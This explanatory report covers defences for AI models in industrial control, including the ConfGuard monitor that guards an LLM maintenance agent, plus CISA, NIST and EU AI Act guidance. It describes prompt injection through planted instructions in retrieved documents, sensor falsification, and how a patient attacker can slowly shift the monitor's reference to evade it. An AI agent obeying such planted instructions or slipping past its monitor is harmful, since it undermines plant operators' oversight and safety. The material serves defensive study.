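Safeguards around a model can stop attacks that training cannot. With authentication, for example, the sensor or controller uses a secret key to compute a code for each reading, and the receiver rejects any reading whose code does not match. An intruder on the network link then cannot alter a reading undetected. Each message also needs a counter or time stamp, or the intruder could replay an old reading with its valid code.

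Authentication does not help if the intruder controls the device that creates the authentication code. Many older field devices don't support authentication, so a plant may be able to protect the link from the controller onwards but not the wire from the sensor to the controller.

Redundant sensors partly close this gap if their readings travel by separate routes. Two level sensors connected to the same controller protect against a broken instrument, but not against someone who has taken over the controller. CISA also recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

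A physical consistency check compares readings that must agree. In the fictional paper mill, the pressure at the bottom of the tank should be 9.81 kilopascals for each metre of water. The mill can calculate the level from the pressure and raise an alarm when the result differs from the reported level by more than 100 mm. The leak lowers the water by 12 mm a minute, so if an attacker keeps the reported level constant, the alarm goes off after a little over eight minutes. By then the tank has lost 2.5 cubic metres.

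Unlike an accuracy figure, this check limits the damage. As long as the pressure reading is genuine, the intruder can't hide a loss of more than about 2.5 cubic metres, however well they know the model. A smaller tolerance would lower that limit but cause more false alarms from ordinary measurement errors.

The plant also needs a way to operate without the model. CISA asks for a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control, and it wants a person involved when AI actively controls equipment. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose their manual skills, so they need to practise manual operation.

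### A monitor for maintenance agents

Arunkumar and colleagues propose ConfGuard, which applies a physical check to remaining-life estimates. ConfGuard protects a maintenance agent, a large language model that reads the estimates, looks up the relevant procedures and raises work orders. An attacker can mislead the agent by falsifying sensor readings or planting instructions in a document it retrieves.

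The physics clock, which did well in the table of adapted attacks, checks each new estimate of a machine's remaining life against earlier ones. Remaining life cannot rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle for every cycle of operation. The clock takes up to 30 of the most recent estimates it has accepted, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and uses the median as its reference. For example, if it accepted estimates of 80 cycles ten cycles ago, 76 five cycles ago and 70 one cycle ago, these imply 70, 71 and 69 cycles now, so the reference is 70. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, a new estimate of 85 passes, while an estimate of 95 goes to a human planner.

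A fixed range check would accept both estimates, since a new engine could have either. On the turbofan data, such a check let a hidden attacker trigger needless maintenance on 52.9% of healthy windows and suppress necessary maintenance on 15.1% of critical ones. The clock reduced these figures to 4.6% and zero for an attacker with a single attempt, but it sent 2.7% of unaltered windows to a planner.

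A patient attacker does much better, because each accepted estimate becomes part of the reference and the attacker can lower the reference in small steps. Arunkumar and colleagues found that an idealised attacker of this kind could trigger a needless maintenance order on 63.8% of healthy windows. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles lowered the figure to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, because the reference became too old to be accurate.

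The same attacker could suppress maintenance on 22.1% of critical windows, with or without the monitor. This limit came from the model rather than the clock. The model's predictions were harder to push up than down, with a median possible rise of 8.8 cycles and a median possible fall of 67.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can make the monitor reject almost all of the agent's decisions. One such attack sent 96.1% of them to human planners. The agent then does nothing harmful, but the planners have to do its work. A sudden rise in rejections across many machines would at least reveal the attack.

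ConfGuard's other check compares the agent's decision (maintain now, inspect or do nothing) with the one a fixed rule derives from the estimate and its margin of error. Planted instructions changed the decision in 29% of cases when the agent had only a defensive prompt, and in none with this check. The zero follows from the design, because the check rejects any decision that departs from the rule. Attackers could still corrupt other details of the work order, such as part numbers, which the check doesn't cover.

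Without the clock, this check raised the success rate of sensor attacks from 54% to 88%, because it forced the agent to follow the falsified estimate even when the agent would otherwise have chosen a cautious inspection. With both checks in place, the rate was 12%. A rule that enforces consistency with a sensor reading is useful only if something else protects the reading.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated engines. In the recordings from the Porto metro compressor, an attacker could suppress maintenance on 50.0% of critical windows without the clock and 18.3% with it. The clock rejected 7.5% of clean windows. The recordings contain only two failures, but the method needs at least 19 complete machine histories to guarantee an average rejection rate of 5% or less. The clock also can't protect a fault classifier, because a class label has no physical rate of change.

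### What official guidance asks for

NIST names three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up under testing: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It notes that all three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy and require extra computation.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Unlike adversarial training, it can guarantee that no change below a certain ℓ2 norm alters that answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies receive the same answer, the guaranteed distance is

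R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32, which would cover a shift of 0.32 standard deviations in one of the 1,664 values in a Tennessee Eastman window. If the attacker shifts all of them equally, the guarantee covers only 0.008 standard deviations per value. Smoothing is therefore better suited to defending against an intruder who can alter a few values than against the attacks in the benchmark.

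Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. NIST says that computational cost and the limited range of supported operations restrict its use. A small fault classifier is a more realistic candidate for verification than a large network.

In their guidance on the whole installation, CISA and its partners ask owners to consider whether an established, simpler technology would meet their needs before they adopt AI. In their example, a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead sets its requirements in advance, including a 25% reduction in downtime and few false alarms. A plant could also require a minimum accuracy under attack.

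The agencies also advise sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent access to the network. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. An agent like the one ConfGuard protects should therefore not replace a plant's safety system, even with both checks.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to them. It sets no numerical threshold, so a provider has to justify its own choice of attacks and budgets.

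The Act treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that monitors a plant's water pressure for safety could therefore fall under Article 15, while a model used only to detect intruders in the plant's network probably would not.
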